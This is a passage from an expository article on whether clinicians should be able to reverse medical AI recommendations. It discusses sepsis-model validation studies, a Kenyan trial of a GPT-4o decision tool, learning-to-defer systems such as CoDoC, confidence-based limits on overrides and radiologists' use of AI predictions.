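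The American College of Physicians (ACP) has changed its position less. ACP (2024) held that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making, and the college took the same position in its August 2026 ethics paper. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) quotes the college's position that physicians' use of AI to support medical decisions should "respect and promote — not replace" their independent judgement.

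Robert Wachter, who expects the best care to come from doctors using AI, concedes that the human in a human–machine team sometimes makes the result worse, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He still thinks people are irreplaceable for tasks such as telling a patient about a grave prognosis. He also warns of a "doorman fallacy". People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them.

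### A better average can hide worse results

A model can be more accurate than clinicians overall but less accurate for one group of patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of ordinary patients but only 60% of patients with cancer, whose other symptoms lead to errors in its output. Clinicians are right for 80% of both groups. Whether the model or the clinicians are more accurate overall then depends on the share of a hospital's patients who have cancer.

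| Right answers per 1,000 patients | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Community hospital: 900 ordinary patients | 828 | 720 |
| Community hospital: 100 patients with cancer | 60 | 80 |
| **Community hospital: total** | **888** | **800** |
| Cancer centre: 200 ordinary patients | 184 | 160 |
| Cancer centre: 800 patients with cancer | 480 | 640 |
| **Cancer centre: total** | **664** | **800** |

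At the community hospital, the model gets 88 more cases right than the clinicians, even though it gets 20 more of the cancer patients wrong. If clinicians reversed it only for those 20 patients, the number of correct cases would rise to 908. At the cancer centre, the same model is far less accurate than the same clinicians. It becomes less accurate than they are once more than 37.5% of patients have cancer.

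In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means there was a 63% chance that it gave a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

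*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies put the sepsis model's area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, while the pooled result from outside studies was 0.65. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. According to Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses by setting a higher threshold for alerts. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because the area under the curve already takes every possible threshold into account.

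The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems that had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version still performed worse at the two purely tertiary centres,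 which treat the most complicated patients, than at the other sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one.

The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model had one. However, the researchers found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differences in the frequency of sepsis would explain. They warn that their figures may overstate the model's performance, because they counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt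 a clinician to order both.

These studies show that a hospital cannot assume the average performance a developer reports will hold for its own patients, but they do not show that the model was worse than clinicians. Nobody proposes treating every patient the model flags.

Hospitals could test models, tune them and switch them off where they do badly instead of relying on clinicians to reverse them, but that works only if somebody does the testing. A test on thousands of patients can reveal a failure that a doctor who sees a few alerts a week would never notice. Developers can also learn from bad results, since the second Epic model beat the first at every site. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, four years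 after the critical study. Where nobody has tested the model, or not since the patients or equipment changed, the clinician's power to reverse it may be the only protection left.

### Better steps, but better outcomes?

Ranji, a physician, answered the *JAMA* essay with a lesson from hospitals' attempts to improve care. Hospitals traditionally assess quality by structures (such as staffing), processes (such as whether a doctor ordered the right test) and patient outcomes. Ranji says hospitals have learned over decades that better processes do not necessarily mean better care. Hospitals have widely adopted some process measures on weak evidence, and such measures often miss things patients care about, such as trust and unintended harm. Many of the studies that favour AI also measure processes, often with simulated patients.

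His example is a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat patients at these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool read what the officer typed into the patient's record and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The officer could ignore the advice.

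Six Kenyan family physicians rated a sample of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

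Ranji concludes that the process improved but the outcome did not. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the trial supports. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients.

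The trial also compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not. No patients received care from AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether AI alone would have done better or worse than either group.

One of its findings supports the other side. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases, so at least 521 of the 805 responses that departed from the advice were unjustified in their view. The physicians were not in the room and may have missed something the officer could see. Still, if officers often set good advice aside, that could be one reason the tool did not do more for patients.

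A reader's comment on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad gives another reason to distrust written cases, which is that an expert has assembled and checked them and removed the contradictions before a model sees them. Real records contain mistakes that doctors copy from one note to the next. The commenter claims to have seen a record that listed the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. Doctors have no false facts to correct in a tidy test case, so it is less surprising that they add nothing to the model there, but a doctor in a clinic may be the only one checking whether the record is true.

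AI working alone would also have to get the facts from patients. TecnoAndroid mentions February 2026 research that found that, in practice, most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the information the models could provide. Emanuel answers such objections by saying that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years.

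He and his co-authors could also apply Ranji's demand for trials with patient outcomes to the clinician's power to overrule. The Kenyan trial does not show that patients benefited from the officers' freedom to ignore the tool, so by that standard it supports keeping that power no more than removing it. Present practice has the modest advantage that hospitals already know roughly how their patients fare under it. That is a good reason to try AI alone on a small scale first, but not to rule it out.

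### What else the clinician is for

Lawyers and engineers call a person who reviews an automated decision the "human in the loop". Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, argues that people want different things from that person and often fail to notice the conflict. The comment draws on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article Price wrote with Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski. System designers may want the clinician to make decisions more accurate. Patients may want a doctor who puts each patient's outcome ahead of the system's average performance, or they may feel that letting a machine make decisions about their body offends their dignity. Physicians may want to stay in control to protect their jobs and prestige.

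Patients may want an explanation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) connects accountability with a clinician's ability to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment. If nobody can inspect how a model reached its answer, a doctor who has to follow that answer can tell the patient what the model recommended but not why. It also seems unfair to hold doctors responsible for decisions they had no power to change.

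Finally, a clinician can notice that the whole system has failed, for instance by attaching one patient's scan to another patient's record. In its framework, the AMA expects physicians to step in when technology fails an individual patient.

Doctors can do much of this work without the power to reverse a model. They can break bad news, explain the options and comfort a frightened patient without changing the diagnosis. Prasad, who accepts that doctors may overrule AI and make outcomes worse, guesses that conversations about the end of life take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and thinks a nurse or another doctor could often have them. Wachter's doorman analogy is a good argument for keeping doctors, but it doesn't show that they need the power to overrule a model.

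Loyalty to the individual patient does not usually conflict with accuracy. If the model is more likely than the doctor to be right about this patient, even after the doctor has considered everything they know, a doctor who cares only about this patient should follow the model.

Accountability is harder to dismiss, but Price doubts that real clinicians can do the checking that others expect of them. He cites 2022 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on when software that informs physicians falls outside its control. To qualify, software could not be used for urgent decisions or offer only one recommendation, and it had to give physicians enough information to evaluate its advice. This assumes that physicians have the time and inclination to evaluate it, but a tired one may simply choose the first item on the list. Holding that physician accountable gives the hospital someone to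 blame but adds little protection against errors. Price adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce, as with software that detects diabetic eye disease without an ophthalmologist. Requiring an expert to approve every answer would remove much of that benefit.

Clinicians need some power to stop the model in order to catch system failures, but that power could be narrow. A hospital could let them suspend the software when they find a mixed-up record, but not replace a diagnosis just because they find it implausible. Intervention can also cause the failure it is supposed to prevent. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerized safety system. They say they chose an example from outside medicine because researchers have paid little attention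 to patients harmed when someone wrongly overruled a correct AI.

### What a disagreement reveals

Pozzi and colleagues examine three ways to settle a disagreement between a clinician and a model.

Deferring to the model is quick, and some philosophers argue that, on the evidence alone, a doctor ought to adopt the conclusion of a more accurate system. But Pozzi and colleagues think claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated. They add that an accurate diagnosis does not settle how to treat the patient, and that deference undervalues a doctor's experience and patients' accounts of their own illness.

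Official guidance tends to protect the clinician's power to overrule the model. The AMA's 2024 principles call for a human who can override a model's output, "with few exceptions". The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when a clinician should use this power, and so also protect a clinician who just dislikes algorithms.

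When a physician and a model disagree, a second physician can decide. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed in 2022 that another physician should give an opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a physician and a model cannot. But a second opinion takes time that an emergency may not allow, and the second physician may suggest yet another treatment.

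In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, whether a second opinion helps depends on how much the model's and the first clinician's errors overlap. Suppose a second clinician decides every disagreement and gets 80% of them right. If the errors are independent, the total correct rises from the model's 900 to 928. If they overlap, it falls to 892. Even 80% may be optimistic when errors overlap, because the disputed cases are mostly ones that clinicians find difficult.

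Pozzi and colleagues would rather not begin by asking who should have the final say. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. Untreated clots can kill, but blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and guidelines do not settle which risk to take. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor sees that the patient is stable and has heard that they are worried about bleeding, so she prefers to monitor them without treatment. She reconsiders because of the disagreement and chooses a shorter course of blood thinners with a lower risk of bleeding.

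In this case, the doctor and the system have used different evidence. In others, they might weigh the same evidence differently, or balance the risks according to different values. A further test can help with a dispute about evidence, but it cannot determine how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject a standard procedure for all disagreements.

They also warn against relaxing when the clinician and the model agree, because both may be wrong. How informative agreement or disagreement is depends on whether the two make the same errors. In the example with independent errors, the shared answer is right in 97% of the cases where the two agree, but the model is right in only 69% of the cases where they disagree, so disagreement is a valuable warning. With overlapping errors, the figures are 91% and 86%, so disagreement is a much weaker signal. The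 clinician and the model also agree on a wrong answer in 80 cases, with no disagreement to prompt a second look.

However, a hospital can use this warning without giving the clinician the last word. It could respond to each disagreement with another test, or combine the two opinions by a fixed rule, as in the simulated groups of physicians and models. Pozzi and colleagues also leave out the hardest question, because their imaginary case assumes a system that performs about as well as clinicians, while the argument for letting the model's answer stand concerns one that performs better. A compromise is also not always safer than either original plan. For example, a short course of blood thinners could cause bleeding and still fail to treat the clot.

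The reply is less convincing when the dispute is about values. Even if a model is better than the doctor at finding clots, neither has special authority on whether avoiding a clot is worth a higher risk of bleeding, and the patient has the best claim to decide.

Disagreement is also less informative if the clinician has already seen the model's answer. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes finding a sepsis alert in a patient's chart before reading the history or examining the patient. Patel began to ask why the alert had appeared instead of what was wrong with the patient, and has seen doctors start antibiotics because of an alert when the signs of infection were unclear. A colleague, Brodkin, answers that doctors working without alerts also fix on a diagnosis too early, and that an alert can make them reconsider. Asking doctors to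 commit to an answer before seeing the model's would protect their independence but may not improve their decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored no better than those who saw the model's analysis first.

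## The case for reversing only in selected cases

A hospital could decide in advance which of a model's recommendations clinicians may reverse. It might follow the model's answer for some patients, leave the decision to the clinician for others, and allow reversals only for the rest. Supporters accept that clinicians know things the model does not, but also that clinicians who are free to reverse any recommendation reverse too many correct ones. They would use records of past cases to decide where to allow reversals, instead of leaving that choice to the individual clinician.

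### How delegation works

To delegate cases between a model and clinicians, a hospital needs three facts about each past case: what the model recommended, what a clinician decided without seeing the recommendation, and what was actually wrong with the patient. The hospital uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinicians err on each kind of case, then multiplies each error rate by the harm such errors do to get an expected loss. It assigns each new case to whichever has the lower expected loss for that kind of case. It can also add the cost of clinicians' time to their expected loss, so that near-ties go to the model.

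The model discussed earlier is more accurate than clinicians for ordinary patients but less accurate for patients with cancer. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to use the model's answer for ordinary patients and the clinicians' answer for patients with cancer. At the cancer centre, this rule gives 824 right answers per 1,000 patients, compared with 800 for the clinicians alone. At the community hospital, where the model is more accurate overall than the clinicians, the rule is still more accurate than either alone.

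The rule works only if the model's errors cluster in recognisable kinds of case, though nobody has to notice that a particular recommendation is wrong. If the model were right for 90% of every kind of patient and clinicians for 80%, the rule would send every case to the model, and the results would be no better than if clinicians always followed it.

### Learning to defer

A person can write a rule for two groups of patients. For thousands of scans that differ in subtle ways, computer scientists have a program learn the rule from data, an approach called "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave it much of its present form. Their system has a classifier, which answers the question, and a rejector, which either uses that answer or passes the case to a person. When all errors are equally bad, the best possible rejector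 follows one rule:

*defer if the expert's chance of being right on this case is at least as high as the classifier's*

Earlier methods trained the classifier first and then added the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag trained both together by treating "pass to the expert" as one more possible answer and rewarding that answer whenever the expert had been right. The classifier can then be poor at cases the expert handles well and use more of its capacity for the others.

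Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with an expert simulated from real people's labels. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system 96.3%. The classifier labeled 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of them. A rival method, which compared separate estimates of the classifier's and the expert's confidence, scored 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. They also tested their method on chest X-rays, but with made-up experts in place of radiologists.

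### CoDoC

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial model. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe CoDoC, a Google and DeepMind system that leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC learns from a "tuning set" of past cases, each with the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the model did better, and it smooths the estimates because a small tuning set contains few patients with the disease. When clinicians did better at a case's score, CoDoC sends the case to them, and they read the scan without the model.

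The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and a third opinion may settle a disagreement.

| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
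| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The second setting cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Google DeepMind (2023) announced a 25% cut in false positives, but the preprint's table shows a drop from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, which is closer to a fifth. The first setting found more cancers but produced about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues counted this as no worse than the usual readers because they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous for a screening programme.

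They also tried CoDoC with five commercial models that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Bangladesh. For three of them, it correctly cleared between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without the disease than the model alone did. It did not improve on the other two, which were the most accurate. To test whether a more flexible rule could, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fit them directly to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it barely beat those two models. The radiologists may still have been right in some cases where the models were wrong, but the confidence score did not identify those cases.

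All of these results come from old records. The researchers used radiologists' past answers to calculate what would have happened if CoDoC had sorted the cases. No radiologist in the study received a case knowing that it had been left to them by a program.

### Tests since then

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real readers' answers. That overlooks CoDoC's earlier test on mammograms, though such tests are rare. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without a model's help. The model was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with help 92.3%. A standard program that chose between the model and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the model alone.

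Sun and colleagues then added the option of sending the case to a radiologist who could see the model's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with about 38% of cases going to radiologists. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers had to pool the radiologists' answers into a single artificial expert, and a real radiologist might do worse. One of the best versions of the rule used only the name of the condition, so it was in effect a list of who should look for what. A hospital could easily adopt such a list, but for a given condition it would treat clear and baffling scans alike. The gain also fits poorly with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that hospitals should rarely send a case to a radiologist assisted by the model.

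Language models can request a missing test result before they answer or defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests this on synthetic cases but cannot grade the deferrals, because there is no clinically validated standard for when a model should hand over a case.

### Patients the model cannot tell apart

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, look for the cases in which a physician adds information that an algorithm could not have supplied. They studied people who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, can help the physician decide whether to admit them.

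Any algorithm that uses only those nine facts must give the same prediction for two patients who share all nine. If physicians tend to admit the one who turns out to need urgent treatment and send the other home, they must be using something else. However, the 2,893 patients in the training data formed 669 such sets, most of them too small to test. Alur and colleagues therefore built larger groups in which patients may differ, but no algorithm of a chosen type can use the differences to predict who will do badly. Formally, a group *S* is "α-indistinguishable" if, for every algorithm *f* of that type,

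*|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α*

Here *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* is the outcome, and the covariance measures how closely the prediction and the outcome move together. If α is close to zero, the algorithms cannot improve the prediction any further within the group. The test then checks whether the physicians' decisions still covary with the outcome there.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients will do badly, and an algorithm can do no better than assign each a 40% risk. Physicians admit 60 of them. If 24 of those 60 do badly, the rate is 40% among both the admitted and the discharged, so the physicians' decisions add no information. If 36 do badly, the rate is 60% among the admitted and 10% among the discharged. Using those two rates as predictions lowers the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0) from 0.24 to 0.18. Alur and colleagues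 prove that the gain over any algorithm of the chosen type is at least four times the squared covariance between admission and outcome, minus 2α. The covariance here is 0.12, which guarantees a gain of about 0.058 if α is zero, compared with the actual gain of 0.06.

For the real patients, the researchers chose decision trees with at most three successive questions, which produced seven groups. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, and improved the predictions most in the fourth. The researchers then made predictions for 724 patients they had held back. The mean squared error was 0.1362 with the physicians' judgement and 0.1442 without it, but the difference was not significant. This is also only weak evidence against a benefit. Because both predictions were for the same patients, there could be a small but consistent improvement even though the intervals around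 the two figures are wide and overlap.

A hospital could use the seven groups to choose which patients physicians should decide on. For each group, it can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the choice to the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Under one policy, physicians decide only in the fourth group, and 86% of decisions are automated. This policy admits 97.4% of the patients who will do badly and 53.6% of those who won't. Physicians admit 77.0% of the patients who won't do badly, but they miss almost none of those who will, and under guidelines, a rule for this decision should catch at least 99% of them. A more cautious policy admits everyone in the highest-risk group and leaves all other decisions to physicians. It automates only 7.6% of decisions and matches the physicians' results exactly, since they admitted everyone in that group.

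The first of these policies is less impressive when compared with the formula alone. Simply admitting everyone who scores above 2 would admit 97% of the patients who will do badly and 57% of the rest. Alur and colleagues also chose the best policies using the same 724 patients on whom they measured performance, which inflates the results. And the physicians' advantage is over a few simple questions about nine facts. A model that used the whole record might already include some of the information the physicians were using.

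### Reversals only below a chosen confidence

A hospital can apply the same idea to reversals by showing clinicians every recommendation but letting them reverse one only when the model's confidence is below a chosen level.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations and 900 are right. Suppose also that clinicians can reverse any recommendation, and that they reverse half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, regardless of the model's confidence.

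| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 590 | 5 | 59 | −54 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 220 | 15 | 22 | −7 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 90 | 30 | 9 | +21 |

The number of right answers falls from 900 to 860 if clinicians may reverse any recommendation, but rises to 921 if they may reverse only those with confidence below 80%. Clinicians are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in every row, but the top row has 59 right answers for every wrong one, so they have far more chances there to reverse a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

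The best cut-off depends on the share of the model's wrong answers that clinicians reverse (*f*) and the share of its right answers that they reverse (*s*). If *c* is the model's chance of being right, reversals help when (1 − *c*) × *f* is greater than *c* × *s*, which means when *c* is below *f*/(*f* + *s*). Here *f* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

If a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital needs separate cut-offs for overruling the model's "yes" and "no" answers. Under the same calculation, with misses weighted by ten, clinicians may change a "no" to a "yes" if the model's estimated chance of disease is at least 2%. They may change a "yes" to a "no" only if that estimate is below one in three.

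### Softer rules

A hospital could also limit reversals without sorting cases by a score, by allowing clinicians to reverse a recommendation only because of a fact the model did not have, such as Meehl's broken leg. Evidence from business suggests that such reversals are the useful ones. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a seller of car parts, where merchants overrode the software 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.8%. Their changes raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, for which the software may have had little history, and lowered profits on products in decline. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses packed some orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because it did not account for goods that fold.

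This rule is harder to apply in a clinic. A doctor may not know which facts the model used, and some impressions from examining a patient are hard to put into words. If "she looks worse than her numbers" counts as a fact the model lacks, almost any reversal can qualify. If it doesn't, the rule may exclude some of the information that Alur and colleagues detected.

A hospital could instead permit any reversal but require a written reason. The effort might deter clinicians who merely dislike the software. After a year the hospital could check which reasons went with correct reversals, but busy clinicians might enter a stock phrase such as "clinical judgement" every time.

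Another option is to send disagreements to a second reader. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how far the clinicians' errors overlap with the model's, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The workload can be manageable. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) reports that radiologists disagreed with a deployed chest X-ray model 6.5% of the time on average. It proposes predicting those disagreements, and estimates that clinicians' workload would fall by 4.8% even if 5% of disagreements about urgent findings received a second reading. That reduction depends on the program wrongly predicting fewer disagreements.

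Grand-Clément and Pauphilet would change the advice instead of the clinician. They use an "adherence level", θ, for how often people follow a recommendation:

*what happens in practice = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice*

Suppose the usual drug works for 80 patients in 100. A model recommends stopping it at one visit and starting a new drug at the next. If the clinician follows both steps, 95 in 100 do well, but if the clinician only stops the old drug, 20 do. With 70% adherence at each visit, 30 patients stay on the old drug, 49 complete the switch and 21 end up with neither drug. About 75 do well, fewer than with the usual treatment. The plan does better than the usual treatment only if adherence at each visit exceeds 80%. A simpler change that needs one visit and works for 88 in 100 would help about 86 at 70% adherence, so it is the better recommendation even though the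 two-visit plan works better when followed in full. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in some problems even rare departures from an algorithm's plan can make results far worse than both the plan and current practice.

### What can go wrong

CoDoC's figures depend on the assumption that clinicians decide the cases the program passes to them just as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using 259 American clinicians and written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, so the model made three predictions per patient. Some clinicians saw all the predictions. For others, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed the message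 "the model defers to you".

On the questions the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI and 50% of the time when they saw its answer. Hiding the answer recovered only part of that loss. Clinicians who saw the deferral message also left more patients untreated than they did with no AI, especially if they had never used AI at work, although all had ticked a box confirming that the model's prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes that deferral shifts errors instead of removing them. That slightly overstates the problem, since clinicians did better when wrong answers were hidden than when they were shown, but undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

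A confidence cut-off could also change how clinicians behave. If they are allowed to reverse only 150 of 1,000 recommendations, they might take that permission as a hint that those 150 are wrong. If they still corrected 30 errors but wrongly reversed 30 of the 90 correct recommendations instead of nine, there would be no net gain.

The rule also needs local data on outcomes, which can take years to collect; the English mammograms required 39 months of follow-up. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved CoDoC to an American screening centre, they tuned it on 8,783 local cases, although they report that as few as 40 were enough for some improvement. Once the rule is running, nobody records what a clinician would have decided in the cases that the model handles alone, so a hospital would have to keep sending some of those cases to clinicians to check that the rule still works.

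Clinicians' accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They propose a program that tracks whether an expert's latest answers were right and sends fewer cases to an expert who is getting tired. It worked with simulated experts, but a hospital that waits years to confirm a cancer cannot measure a radiologist's accuracy on the same day.

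A rule that reduces the total number of errors can also concentrate them on one group of people. Mozannar and Sontag saw this in a test on offensive tweets. Their classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for the simulated expert. When the rival method divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert by confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

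Past cases are also a poor guide to rare failures. A tuning set of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one case in 10,000. If a new scanner or a mixed-up record makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence, a confidence cut-off forbids the reversal the patient needs. An exception could let clinicians suspend the software for such faults, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the model had failed. The rule would then protect patients from bad reversals only if clinicians used the exception sparingly.

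## Whether clinicians can tell which recommendations are wrong

The three positions rest on different views of how well clinicians can tell a model's mistakes from its correct answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians had to be at least 2.25 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one, or six times as likely if their errors overlapped with the model's. Experiments can test whether real clinicians manage this, because researchers have a standard for judging each recommendation.

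### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists diagnose old chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier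 answers. Others read 50 X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

Before they started, the radiologists watched a video, read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and answered test questions. They knew the AI used only the image. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate.

The AI was a research model published in 2019, so the experiment cannot show how radiologists would use a current one. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, who read every X-ray with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. A participant who correctly spotted something the specialists had missed would therefore be scored as less accurate.

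The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI's area under the curve was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's estimate reached 0.88, outperforming 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and they could have been more accurate if they had combined it correctly with the AI's prediction.

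When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict. Without AI or clinical history, their estimates were off by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The AI increased this error by 0.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or about 4%, which confirms that contextual information helps a little for these two findings. Some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but they did no better than the others, so a lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

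Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted a near-zero chance of a finding, but worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Those who had been unsure of their own reading also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse.

### Why accurate predictions made some readings worse

In Agarwal and colleagues' equation from the first section, *b* is the weight on the model's output and *d* is the weight on the clinician's own reading. Both should be 1. The version that best fits the radiologists' answers has *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. It also assumes they treated the AI's prediction as if it came from separate evidence, although the AI had used the same X-ray.

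Suppose 20% of all patients have a cloudy patch, and the AI gives one patient a 50% chance of having one. For patients in general, this prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4, because it raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. A radiologist has read the patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. She considers a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, which was roughly the median view in the experiment, so she recommends follow-up if the chance is above one in three. Her estimate is below that, so she would not recommend it without the AI.

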